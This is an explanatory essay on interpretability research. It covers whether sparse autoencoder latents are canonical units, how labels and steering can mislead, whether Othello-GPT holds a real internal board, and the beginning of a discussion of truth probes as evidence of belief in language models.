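Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether this happens in practice. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They mostly studied eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI.

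Researchers already knew about feature splitting, in which one latent in a small autoencoder corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, had split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. If splitting were the only difference, the small autoencoder's list of concepts would be a coarser version of the larger one's.

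To check this, Leask and colleagues "stitched" autoencoders together by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if a latent adds information that the smaller autoencoder lacked, and gets worse if it duplicates information already there, because that information now goes in twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they instead classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

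By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.589, about twice the rise in the larger one. The smaller autoencoder was therefore missing some of the information, not just representing the phrase with a broader latent.

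Average error kept falling as the lists grew, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. This is good evidence that the smaller lists are incomplete, but it doesn't rule out a complete list at some larger size.

To test atomicity, they trained a "meta-autoencoder" on the 49,152 directions that another autoencoder had learned, instead of on the model's activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them on average to reconstruct each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein was broken into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The pieces for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given only descriptions of the pieces and asked which of five directions they came from. It chose correctly for 73% of a sample of 1,000 directions, compared with 20% expected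 from guessing.

The pieces also resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2, which supports the idea that large autoencoders combine concepts that small ones represent separately. But the test with five options was fairly easy, since the four wrong options were random. The meta-autoencoder also explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions. "German", "scientist" and "famous" describe Max Planck equally well, so whatever makes the direction specific to Einstein could be in the variance that the pieces don't explain.

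More generally, the pieces that make up a vector need not be pieces of a concept. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild the words from a stock of them, but the strips wouldn't be parts of what the words mean. The Einstein pieces are better candidates because they are interpretable and the strips are not, but a successful reconstruction alone doesn't make them components of the concept.

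### Training the autoencoder again

Uniqueness is easier to test, because one can train two autoencoders of the same size on the same data from different random starting values and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for several models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs.

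Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They paired the latents from two runs to match as closely as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarities, ignoring sign. For TopK autoencoders on a language model's activations, the average was about 0.80. This doesn't directly contradict the 30% figure, because an average of 0.80 could mean that 80% of the latents match perfectly and the rest don't match at all, or that every latent has a partner about 37 degrees away. Whether the second case counts as finding the same latents depends on how close a match one requires.

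The two papers disagree about which type of autoencoder is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK depended more on the random start than the older type with a penalty. Song and colleagues found TopK much better on artificial data built from 16 known directions, three active at a time. TopK recovered the directions with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for the older type. But they gave the autoencoder the correct number of directions and the correct number active at once, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

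There is also a mathematical argument that a unique list is possible. It requires that no two different codes with at most *k* active latents produce the same vector. A list containing "red", "square" and "red square" would fail this test, because it can produce (1, 1) either from "red square" alone or from "red" and "square" together. If two lists of the same length both pass, and both reconstruct a suitable set of examples exactly, they must be identical apart from the order and scaling of their items.

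This is a real result, but trained autoencoders don't reconstruct activations exactly, and the theorem uses an enormous set of examples. For 32,768 latents with 50 active at a time, its formula gives more than 10³⁰⁰. Fewer may be enough in practice, as they were in the artificial test. The theorem compares only lists of the same length, so it has no bearing on Leask and colleagues' finding that lists of different lengths differ in kind.

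More recently, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the stable latents carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. They are not just noise, though, because each run finds different directions within roughly the same small region of activation space. The paper calls this basis ambiguity, since different sets of axes can describe the same region.

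### Latents that miss, and labels that mislead

Even a stable latent may not do what its label suggests. Reading the text that activates a latent shows what it responds to, but doesn't reveal related text that fails to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had the model write ten similar ones, and checked how many of the new passages also activated the latent. For a watermelon latent, the new passages might include one about a watermelon-eating contest.

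They tested an autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 that scored highly on a standard measure of interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The new passages were mostly fair tests, since human judges who compared the missed ones with passages that had activated the latent rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", against 83% of genuine examples.

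Larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity on average, with scores of 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for a million. These figures exclude latents that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passages, which together made up 79% of latents at the largest size. The figures therefore describe latents that are active more often and are probably simpler.

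Feature absorption is one known cause of misses. Suppose an autoencoder has a latent for women's names and another for the name Lily. Both should be active on "Lily", but the code is sparser if only the Lily latent is. Training can therefore turn the general latent into one for women's names other than Lily, while its label is still "women's names". Someone who used it to find every woman's name in a text would miss "Lily" without any warning.

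Labels can also be too narrow. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B with public autoencoders. One latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Another latent, in layer 29, also had a coffee label but responded to "coffin" too. When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

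The second latent seems to respond to the letters "coff". Its behaviour is consistent once we drop the coffee label, so it would be odd to call it a failed representation of coffee. Similarly, a latent labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" turned out to respond to exposure in photography. But as with the neuron for cats and cars, it is hard to tell whether such a latent combines several concepts or just has a bad description.

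Steering (turning a latent up or down to change the output) was also fragile. It worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones. The right strength varied from latent to latent. Steering did work well for several more abstract latents, including one for regret and sadness. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so they can't say how common the failures are. Grindrod adds that noticeable steering usually requires pushing a latent beyond any strength it would normally reach. An effect at that strength shows that the direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the direction does in ordinary use.

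### What researchers mean by "feature"

It would be easier to decide whether autoencoders find the model's features if researchers agreed on what a feature is. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, admit that there is no satisfying formal definition. People use the word in at least four ways:

- **A property of the input that the model computes**, such as whether the text mentions coffee. This is how Leask and colleagues define it.
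- **A pattern of activations that people can interpret**, which is Grindrod's working definition.
- **A unit in the autoencoder**, whatever it does. Ronge and colleagues adopt this meaning from Templeton and colleagues.
- **A basic unit of the model's own computation**, which is what the autoencoder is supposed to find.

Something can be a feature under one of these definitions but not another. About 65% of the units in Anthropic's largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, so they are features only in the autoencoder sense. A direction that the model relies on but nobody can interpret would be a basic unit of computation without being an interpretable pattern. The first definition is about content (what is represented) and the others are about vehicles (the internal states that represent it). A researcher who says that two models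 "share a feature" could therefore mean that both detect coffee, or that they detect it in the same way.

Researchers also disagree about whether a feature has to be a single direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, and the strength along a direction corresponds to the intensity of the concept. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, which covers some concepts, from a strong version, which covers all of them. The successes of probes and steering support the weak version, but researchers have found counterexamples to the strong one in some models. In GPT-2, the reconstructed activations for the days of the week form a loop. If the whole loop is one feature, a list of seven directions leaves out the order of the days and treats them as separate items when they are not.

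### Does "no unique list" mean "no real units"?

A method can fail to find units that exist. In Song and colleagues' artificial test, the data were built from 16 directions, and the standard autoencoder still recovered them poorly. The results above therefore don't show that models have no real units and that researchers impose them.

Lists can also differ because they describe the same thing at different levels of detail. A list of species and a list of genera can both be correct, even though one is longer. Similarly, if a model sometimes uses "dog" and sometimes "poodle", an autoencoder that finds only one of them has still found something real. This argument is weaker for "red square", which may be on the list only because the sparsity penalty favours compounds.

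When different sets of directions describe the same region of a model's activation space equally well, the region may be real even though no one set is correct. Similarly, a field can be mapped with many pairs of axes, and some claims about it, such as its area, are true whichever pair is used. If different training runs keep finding the same region, researchers should probably report the region and stop trying to name each direction within it.

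Agreement between runs doesn't show that the shared latents are the model's units, either. Every autoencoder with the same penalty might learn a "red square" latent because the penalty favors it, even if the model represents color and shape separately. Neurons are an even clearer case, because the model's design fixes the list of neurons and everyone gets the same one. This makes neurons convenient and is part of the appeal of returning to them, as Tigges and colleagues have, but it doesn't make each one a concept.

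Finding different lists of features isn't enough to show that there are no real units. If two lists predicted the effects of interventions equally well on many kinds of text, but had no stable region or simple translation in common, it would be hard to say what either list correctly described. The existing experiments don't show this. Paulo and Belrose conclude more modestly that we should treat an autoencoder's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete and universal list of what the model uses.

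### Better methods, or a list for the task

Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers could either look for a method that does find canonical units, or give up on finding them and choose the autoencoder size that works best for a given task.

Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A longer, sparser list of latents would reduce the error, but the extreme case is one latent per example, which explains nothing. They suggest that penalising the total length of the description might work better than penalising the number of active latents. This would count against a list of 10,000 coloured shapes if 200 items could describe the same things. They also propose studying how directions relate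 to one another, decomposing the weights as well as the activations, and training models that are easier to take apart.

The Matryoshka autoencoder, one existing improvement, divides its list of latents into nested groups and trains the smaller groups to reconstruct the activations without the rest. This pushes the first latents towards general concepts and reduces absorption and compounds. But Tian and colleagues found that its latents became less sensitive as the list got longer, as did those of every other type they tested.

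One reason to choose a list to suit the task is that some tasks need much less than a complete inventory. For example, one latent matched grammatical acceptability better than a standard test's official labels did. But Sharkey and colleagues say that often no small set of latents corresponds to the concept a researcher needs. The training text also matters. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack good latents for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have them. Researchers can also get lists of directions by other means, as with Claude's J-space.

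I think people disagree largely because they want to make different claims. Someone who wants to detect refusals needs a latent that responds to nearly all of them and little else, and can test for that directly. Claiming that a model contains *no* dangerous goal or concept requires some assurance that the list is complete, which a pragmatic choice of list can't provide. Pragmatists also need some stability because, as Song and colleagues point out, researchers have to interpret and label everything again if retraining changes the latents.

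### Are word meanings made of features?

Philosophers of language have had a similar argument about words. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) defines semantic holism as the thesis that what an expression means depends on its relations to many or all other expressions in the same language. Atomists think that some words have their meanings independently of other words, and others hold positions in between.

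Language models seem to fit holism well, because they learn from text and place words with similar meanings close together. Grindrod and two co-authors argued that a word's meaning, as a model captures it, consists in how close the word is to other words, not in its position in any particular space. Two models with completely different numbers could then capture the same meaning if the word had the same neighbours in both. This answers an old objection from Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who doubted that holists had any usable notion of similarity of meaning.

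Autoencoders seem to offer a rival account, in which a word's meaning is a combination of features. "King" might be *masculine* plus *royal* plus *leader*, whatever its neighbours are. In a sentence about a toy lion, the model might remove *ferocious* from "lion" and add *cuddly*. This wouldn't strictly refute holism, because every word might still be related to every feature in some way. But most philosophers who thought meanings have parts assumed that "breakfast" is not related to *man*.

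Grindrod (2026) rejects this account, mainly because the latents don't look like parts of meanings. He examined the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, where few latents were active, which should make it a favourable case for that account. The strongest latent was for "grow" and its variants, and it already contains nearly all of the word's meaning. The others, for the ending "-ing", the first person, and verbs involving the body, mostly describe how the word appears in the sentence. A random sample of latents from Gemma included sports injuries, air conditioning and the "namespace" keyword in computer code, none of which is a plausible ingredient of other meanings. When there are more latents than words in the vocabulary, nothing in training favours a small set of basic ones.

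Grindrod also discusses an objection from Fodor to the idea that meanings have parts. If "red" means *coloured* plus something else, it is unclear what the other part could be. Anything that picks out red things already picks out coloured things, so the part *coloured* seems redundant. Features with strengths add a further difficulty, since it is unclear what it would mean for a king to be half as royal. He leaves this problem open. The Einstein decomposition has a similar gap, because its pieces don't add up to Einstein, and the remainder is hard to describe without mentioning him.

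Grindrod proposes instead to add features to the network of similar meanings, alongside words. This works only if features are countable. There are infinitely many directions between any two, and if all of them were features, we couldn't draw a network of separate items. He replies that meaning isn't continuous in this way. For example, the directions for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall are close together in Claude, but we wouldn't expect to find another meaningful feature between them.

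That is plausible for people but less plausible for the unstable latents, because each training run picks different directions from the same region. His earlier reply to Fodor and Lepore compared the neighbours of the same word in two spaces, which is possible because a word like "king" is the same word in both. Retraining the autoencoder can change the features themselves, so one would have to decide which features are the same before comparing their neighbours. This difficulty doesn't affect holism about words in language models, but extending holism to features will probably require using only the stable ones or treating whole regions as the items to compare.

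## The board inside Othello-GPT: when does information count as a representation?

It is hard to judge whether a neuron or an autoencoder latent stands for a concept, partly because nobody has the correct answer to check against. In a board game, however, anyone who knows the rules and the moves so far can work out exactly what is on every square. This is why a small network called Othello-GPT became the standard example in arguments about whether language models represent a world or only pick up patterns in text.

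In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns the trapped discs over, which changes their colour. A single move can trap discs along several lines, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

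### A model trained on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and 512 numbers per token in its residual stream. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is free at the start of the game. Each game was a list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", and the model learned to predict the next move. The training data didn't include the board, the colours or the rules, so the model would have to learn even that C4 is next to C5.

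One version of Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on a set drawn from about 140,000 games between human players. On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

The model could not have done this by memorizing games. Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. That copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data. There is also no obvious shortcut. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not on some simple feature of the previous move.

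Li and colleagues suspected that the network had a "world model", by which they meant an understandable internal model of the process that produces the sequences. They looked for a model of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations.

Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% on the synthetic version, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Two-layer probes got the error down to 1.7% in the seventh layer of the trained model, but never below 25.4% on the untrained one. A two-layer probe can do some computation itself, so it might have been working out the board from leftover traces of the moves. If so, it should have had some success with the untrained network too, though the traces there might be harder to use.

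### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model does represent the board in a simple linear form, contrary to what Li and colleagues had concluded. They changed the labels, training linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the current player. These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on black and white.

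A little algebra explains why the labels make such a difference. For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let *t* be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

*c* = *m* × *t*

Suppose the network stores *m* along some direction. A black disc gives 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so if the data contain equal numbers of black's and white's turns, the average for black discs along that direction is ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0. The average for white discs is also 0. A linear probe for colour therefore can't use this direction to tell black discs from white ones, even though the direction always gives the correct value of *m*.

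A linear probe still can't recover a disc's colour if the network also stores whose turn it is, *t*, along another direction. The probe can compute only a weighted sum, *am* + *bt*. This equals *a* + *b* or −(*a* + *b*) for black discs and *a* − *b* or −(*a* − *b*) for white discs, so no threshold separates the colours. A two-layer probe can separate them with one unit for max(0, *m* + *t*) and another for max(0, −*m* − *t*), because the sum of the two is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

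This also roughly accounts for the 75%. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right 53% + ½ × 47% of the time, or about 76%.

The original linear probes had therefore failed because the researchers had trained them to distinguish black pieces from white ones. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, since colour is the obvious way for a person to classify the pieces but not for a system that predicts moves for alternating players. They also found attention heads that attended only to every other move, which fits a representation of the board organised by player.

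However, they don't claim that "mine" is simply the right description. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron storing the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. Which feature is the natural one may depend on the observer.

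The "empty" direction has a similar ambiguity. In the first layer, it points roughly opposite to the attention heads' output when a move has been played (average cosine similarity −0.86). So in this network, "A4 is empty" is nearly the same state as "A4 has not appeared in the list". Discs never leave an Othello board, so the two are true at exactly the same times in any legal game, and we can't use legal games to determine whether the state is about the square or the text.

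### Editing the board

Both teams also tried changing the board encoded in the activations to find out whether the network uses it. Li and colleagues picked one square in a partial game and changed the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square switched to the other colour. They did this at the last move and repeated it in every layer from a chosen one onwards, because later layers otherwise restored information about the old board.

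If the edited board allowed eight legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the model's eight most probable predictions and counted every illegal move included and every legal move missing. The average was 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move included displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means the predictions were perfect in at least 94% of the 1,000 cases.

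A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The edits worked there too, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without them. This is hard to explain if the model had learned only which moves tend to go together, because no legal game reaches these positions.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler method. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream left 0.10 errors on average, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had just flipped. Subtracting it made the model respond as if the disc had not been flipped, though less reliably. This left 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the intervention.

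### What a representation needs

These results make the board a good test case for the strict sense of "representation". Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions from different theories. The internal states should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from some process of selection. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks four conditions are together enough, without claiming that all are necessary. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

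**Information.** On one strict definition, from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that E6 is black only if E6 is certain to be black when the state occurs. Yetman uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the square, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is what remains once we know the activations. If 53% of squares are empty and the rest are evenly split between black and white, *H*(*X*) is about 1.47 bits. If a probe that reads the activations is wrong 1.7% of the time, Fano's inequality limits *H*(*X*|*Y*) to at most about 0.14 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 1.33 of the 1.47 bits.

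Goldstein and Levinstein credit the philosopher Harding with connecting informational theories of this kind to probing. Othello-GPT does very well by this standard, but so does the list of moves, which carries all 1.47 bits because it determines the whole board. Nobody would say the text "F5 D6 C3" represents the colour of every disc. Showing that something carries information therefore does little to establish that it is a representation, unless the information is in a form that the rest of the system can use.

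Yetman requires a representation to have effects that fit its content. If he could use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk, the map would affect what happened in his kitchen, but its information about streets would play no part. The edits to Othello-GPT meet this requirement better than most interventions on language models do. Changing the state for E6 made the model output the moves that would be legal if the disc on E6 had the other colour.

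Goldstein and Levinstein raise the worry that a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and report a board that the network never computed. Their main answer is that when researchers edited the activations so that the probe reported a different board, the network's moves changed precisely to fit that board. There would be no reason for this if the board existed only in the probe.

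Structural theories compare a representation to a map, whose parts are related to one another in the same way as the places they stand for. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' directions for all the squares and drew lines between neighbouring squares. The result for the trained network looked somewhat like the board's grid. But an untrained network also gave a grid, though a jumbled one, so some of the pattern may come from the probes and the game data.

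Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for structure without probes. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. They then learned a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the two then matched. On synthetic games, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 across pairs of models, even when the method had no matched examples to learn from. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

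I don't find this convincing. Two models that process the same moves and predict the same outputs might well have similar activations even if neither represents a board. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games they chose an illegal move 27 to 38% of the time, so what they had in common was not an accurate grasp of the rules. Yuan and Søgaard did show examples in which the square whose embedding was most similar to the predicted square's was next to it on the board, which bears more directly on structure. But neighbouring squares tend to become playable in similar situations, so a model could learn similar embeddings for them from the move lists alone.

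**Function.** Theories based on function require some process of selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is one. Training rewarded Othello-GPT only for predicting moves well, but it could still have selected for a correct board because that helps prediction, just as evolution selected for hearts because circulating blood helps animals survive. It is less clear what the function is. The state for E6 could have the function of tracking the disc on E6, or of tracking whatever about E6 affects the next legal moves. The neuron for V shapes raised the same problem, which matters again when researchers ask how the model generalises.

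A representation must be able to be wrong. When Li and colleagues edited the model's internal state to change a square, the prompt still contained the moves that led to the original board, so the edited state was wrong about the actual game. The model then predicted moves that fitted the edited board. This is what misrepresentation should look like, but the researchers caused the error deliberately.

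Natural mistakes would be better evidence. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the model gave to illegal moves, a stricter test than checking its top prediction. This probability stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58. Nanda and colleagues had found that their probes also read the board less accurately near the end. For each illegal prediction, one could check whether the board in the activations is wrong in a way that would make the move legal, and then correct it. If the model went back to predicting legal moves, that would show that the incorrect board had caused the mistake. Without the correction, the two kinds of error might occur together only because both are more common late in the game.

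Requiring that a representation can be wrong is different from requiring that it lead to success. Some philosophers tie representation to successful behaviour, but Yetman thinks this goes too far, because someone who always holds a map the wrong way round reliably gets lost and still has a map. Similarly, Othello-GPT could be retrained to predict only illegal moves. If it did this by using the same internal board to pick squares that break the rules, it would represent the board as well as before.

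### A board, or many small rules?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as finding that the model first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Neither step has to follow a general rule. According to Cao and colleagues, the 2024 blog post "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, describes a neuron that becomes active after a particular kind of trapping move and updates the board by flipping the opponent's discs. The 2025 study fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, with facts about the board as inputs, which turned the neuron's behaviour into a list of conditions. The neurons that check whether a move would trap discs were mostly in layers 5 and 6.

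A rule of this kind might be "if A4 is empty, B4 is yours and C4 is mine, make A4 more likely". A network with hundreds of such rules has no single place where it stores the principle that a move must trap discs. It could also have the rule for one corner of the board but lack the matching rule for another.

I think this tells us more about how the model computes than about whether it represents the board. Legality in Othello is a long list of local conditions, because a player has to check up to eight lines from every empty square, and a programmer might well write the check that way. Rules that read "B4 is yours" from one internal state and write "A4 is legal" to another also depend on the first state carrying that information. If anything, neurons that respond to conditions on the board support the claim that later layers use information about the board.

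Rules that bypass the board are a bigger problem. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that had all 64 squares right with the first layer that had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the board filled up. This still happened when they counted only the squares needed to make the legal moves playable. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may use simpler clues, such as whether an empty square is surrounded.

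Yet editing the model's internal board after move 30 still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without edits. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same job, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it with the board later. Either way, the board is only one of the things that determine the model's moves.

Cao and colleagues add that a model of a game should include how positions change as well as the positions themselves. They gave the model games containing an illegal move and found that linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish types of violation, such as playing on an occupied square. They also tried a measure that needs no labels, based on how far the activations move from one turn to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with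 50% for guessing. An autoencoder raised this to about 75%. These results suggest that the activations carry information about violations, but Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the model uses that information.

### Does the model learn new things in terms of the board?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) propose testing a network's behaviour instead of examining its activations. They reason that scientists use a model of the world to draw conclusions from a small amount of new data, so a network that has learned such a model should do the same. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, and implied different laws of gravity for different samples of data.

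For a game, the method starts by giving every board position a label of 0 or 1 at random. The researchers train the model further on a few labelled games, look at the labels it predicts for other games, and repeat this with new random labels. No prediction for an unlabelled board is right or wrong. What matters is which games get the same one. They calculate two scores:

- The tendency to *respect* state is how often two lists of moves that lead to the same board get the same prediction.
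- The tendency to *distinguish* state is how often two lists that lead to different boards get different predictions.

A model needs both. One that predicted 0 for everything would respect state perfectly but would not distinguish any boards at all.

Vafa and colleagues found that, in Othello, models tended to generalise according to the set of legal next moves rather than the board. When two positions differed in the colour of several discs but allowed the same moves, the models tended to treat them alike. This fits the less generous reading of the internal board's function, that its states track whatever matters for the next move.

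The earlier edits may still have changed a board representation that the network uses. A network can represent the board in its middle layers, use it to find the legal moves, and keep mostly information about those moves in its final layer, where further training could most easily use it. Li and colleagues found that the error of their two-layer probes rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth, which is at least consistent with this. The model's activations also contain the history of the game, which the model could generalise from instead of the board.

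But some people use "world model" to mean knowledge that a system could apply to new questions, as Newton's laws apply to tides as well as orbits. The result does count against the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model in this more ambitious sense. There is good evidence that it has an internal board that helps it choose the next move, but not much evidence of this broader knowledge.

Whether Othello-GPT has a world model may also depend on its training data, even when the network's design is the same. Cao and colleagues report an earlier test by Vafa and others in which a version trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The version trained on synthetic games did not have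 this problem. Li and colleagues' probes had also recovered the board less accurately from the championship model, with an error of at least 9.4%.

### How powerful may the mapping be?

The case that Othello-GPT represents the board rests mostly on interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions aren't enough unless researchers limit how they connect activations to concepts.

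Their target is a method called causal abstraction. The researcher writes down an algorithm, such as "work out the board, then list the legal moves", and looks for a mapping from its steps to parts of the network's activations. To test the mapping, the researcher copies the activations matched to the board while the network processes one game, inserts them while it processes another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. If the output reliably changes that way, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

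Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some activations that produce it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the exact input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do with it, and produce activations that give the required answer. Since the mapping can carry out the algorithm itself, a match is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

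They also show that this can happen in practice. One experiment used sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first checks the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, although those models can't do the task at all.

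The proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new cases. The mapping that Sutter and colleagues learned did poorly on sentences with names it had not been trained on. Linear mappings also gave more sensible results, coming close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model and improving roughly as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the information is stored linearly, but admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings.

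The criticism that Sutter and colleagues make of causal abstraction experiments applies less to the edits to Othello-GPT. In causal abstraction, researchers typically train the mapping on the outputs they want an intervention to produce. Nanda and colleagues trained their probe's directions only to read the board. When they added one of these directions to the activations, the model's predictions changed to the correct new set of legal moves, although the probe had not been trained to produce that change. They could choose which layers to change and how strongly, but this gave them far less freedom than a mapping would need to look up the answer for each game.

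A strict limit on the mapping can make researchers miss a representation. If they had accepted only linear probes and kept testing for black and white pieces, they would have concluded that Othello-GPT had no representation of the board.

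## True and false sentences: when does a representation count as a belief?

Othello-GPT's internal board is good evidence that a network can represent a state of affairs. Belief requires more, because a model can represent a claim without accepting it, just as a person can read "Paris is in Australia" and reject it. Researchers have therefore looked for a further state that marks which sentences are true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that such a marker would have to tag a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a level of confidence, and help determine the model's output.

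Researchers look inside language models partly because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on them. If you let someone choose between winning a dollar if it rains tomorrow and winning a dollar if it snows, the choice shows which they think is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar and may have no use for it. But researchers can read and change its activations far more easily than they could a person's brain activity.

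The main practical reason to look for beliefs in a language model is to detect lies. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe. Jokes, fiction and honest mistakes also produce false sentences, so a lie detector that works on internal states has to find something like belief first.

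### Early truth probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell gave a model true and false statements on various topics, one at a time, and saved its activations at one layer. They then trained a small neural network to predict from the activations whether each statement was true (method as described in Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, *Truth is Universal*, 2024). The network predicted this with high accuracy.

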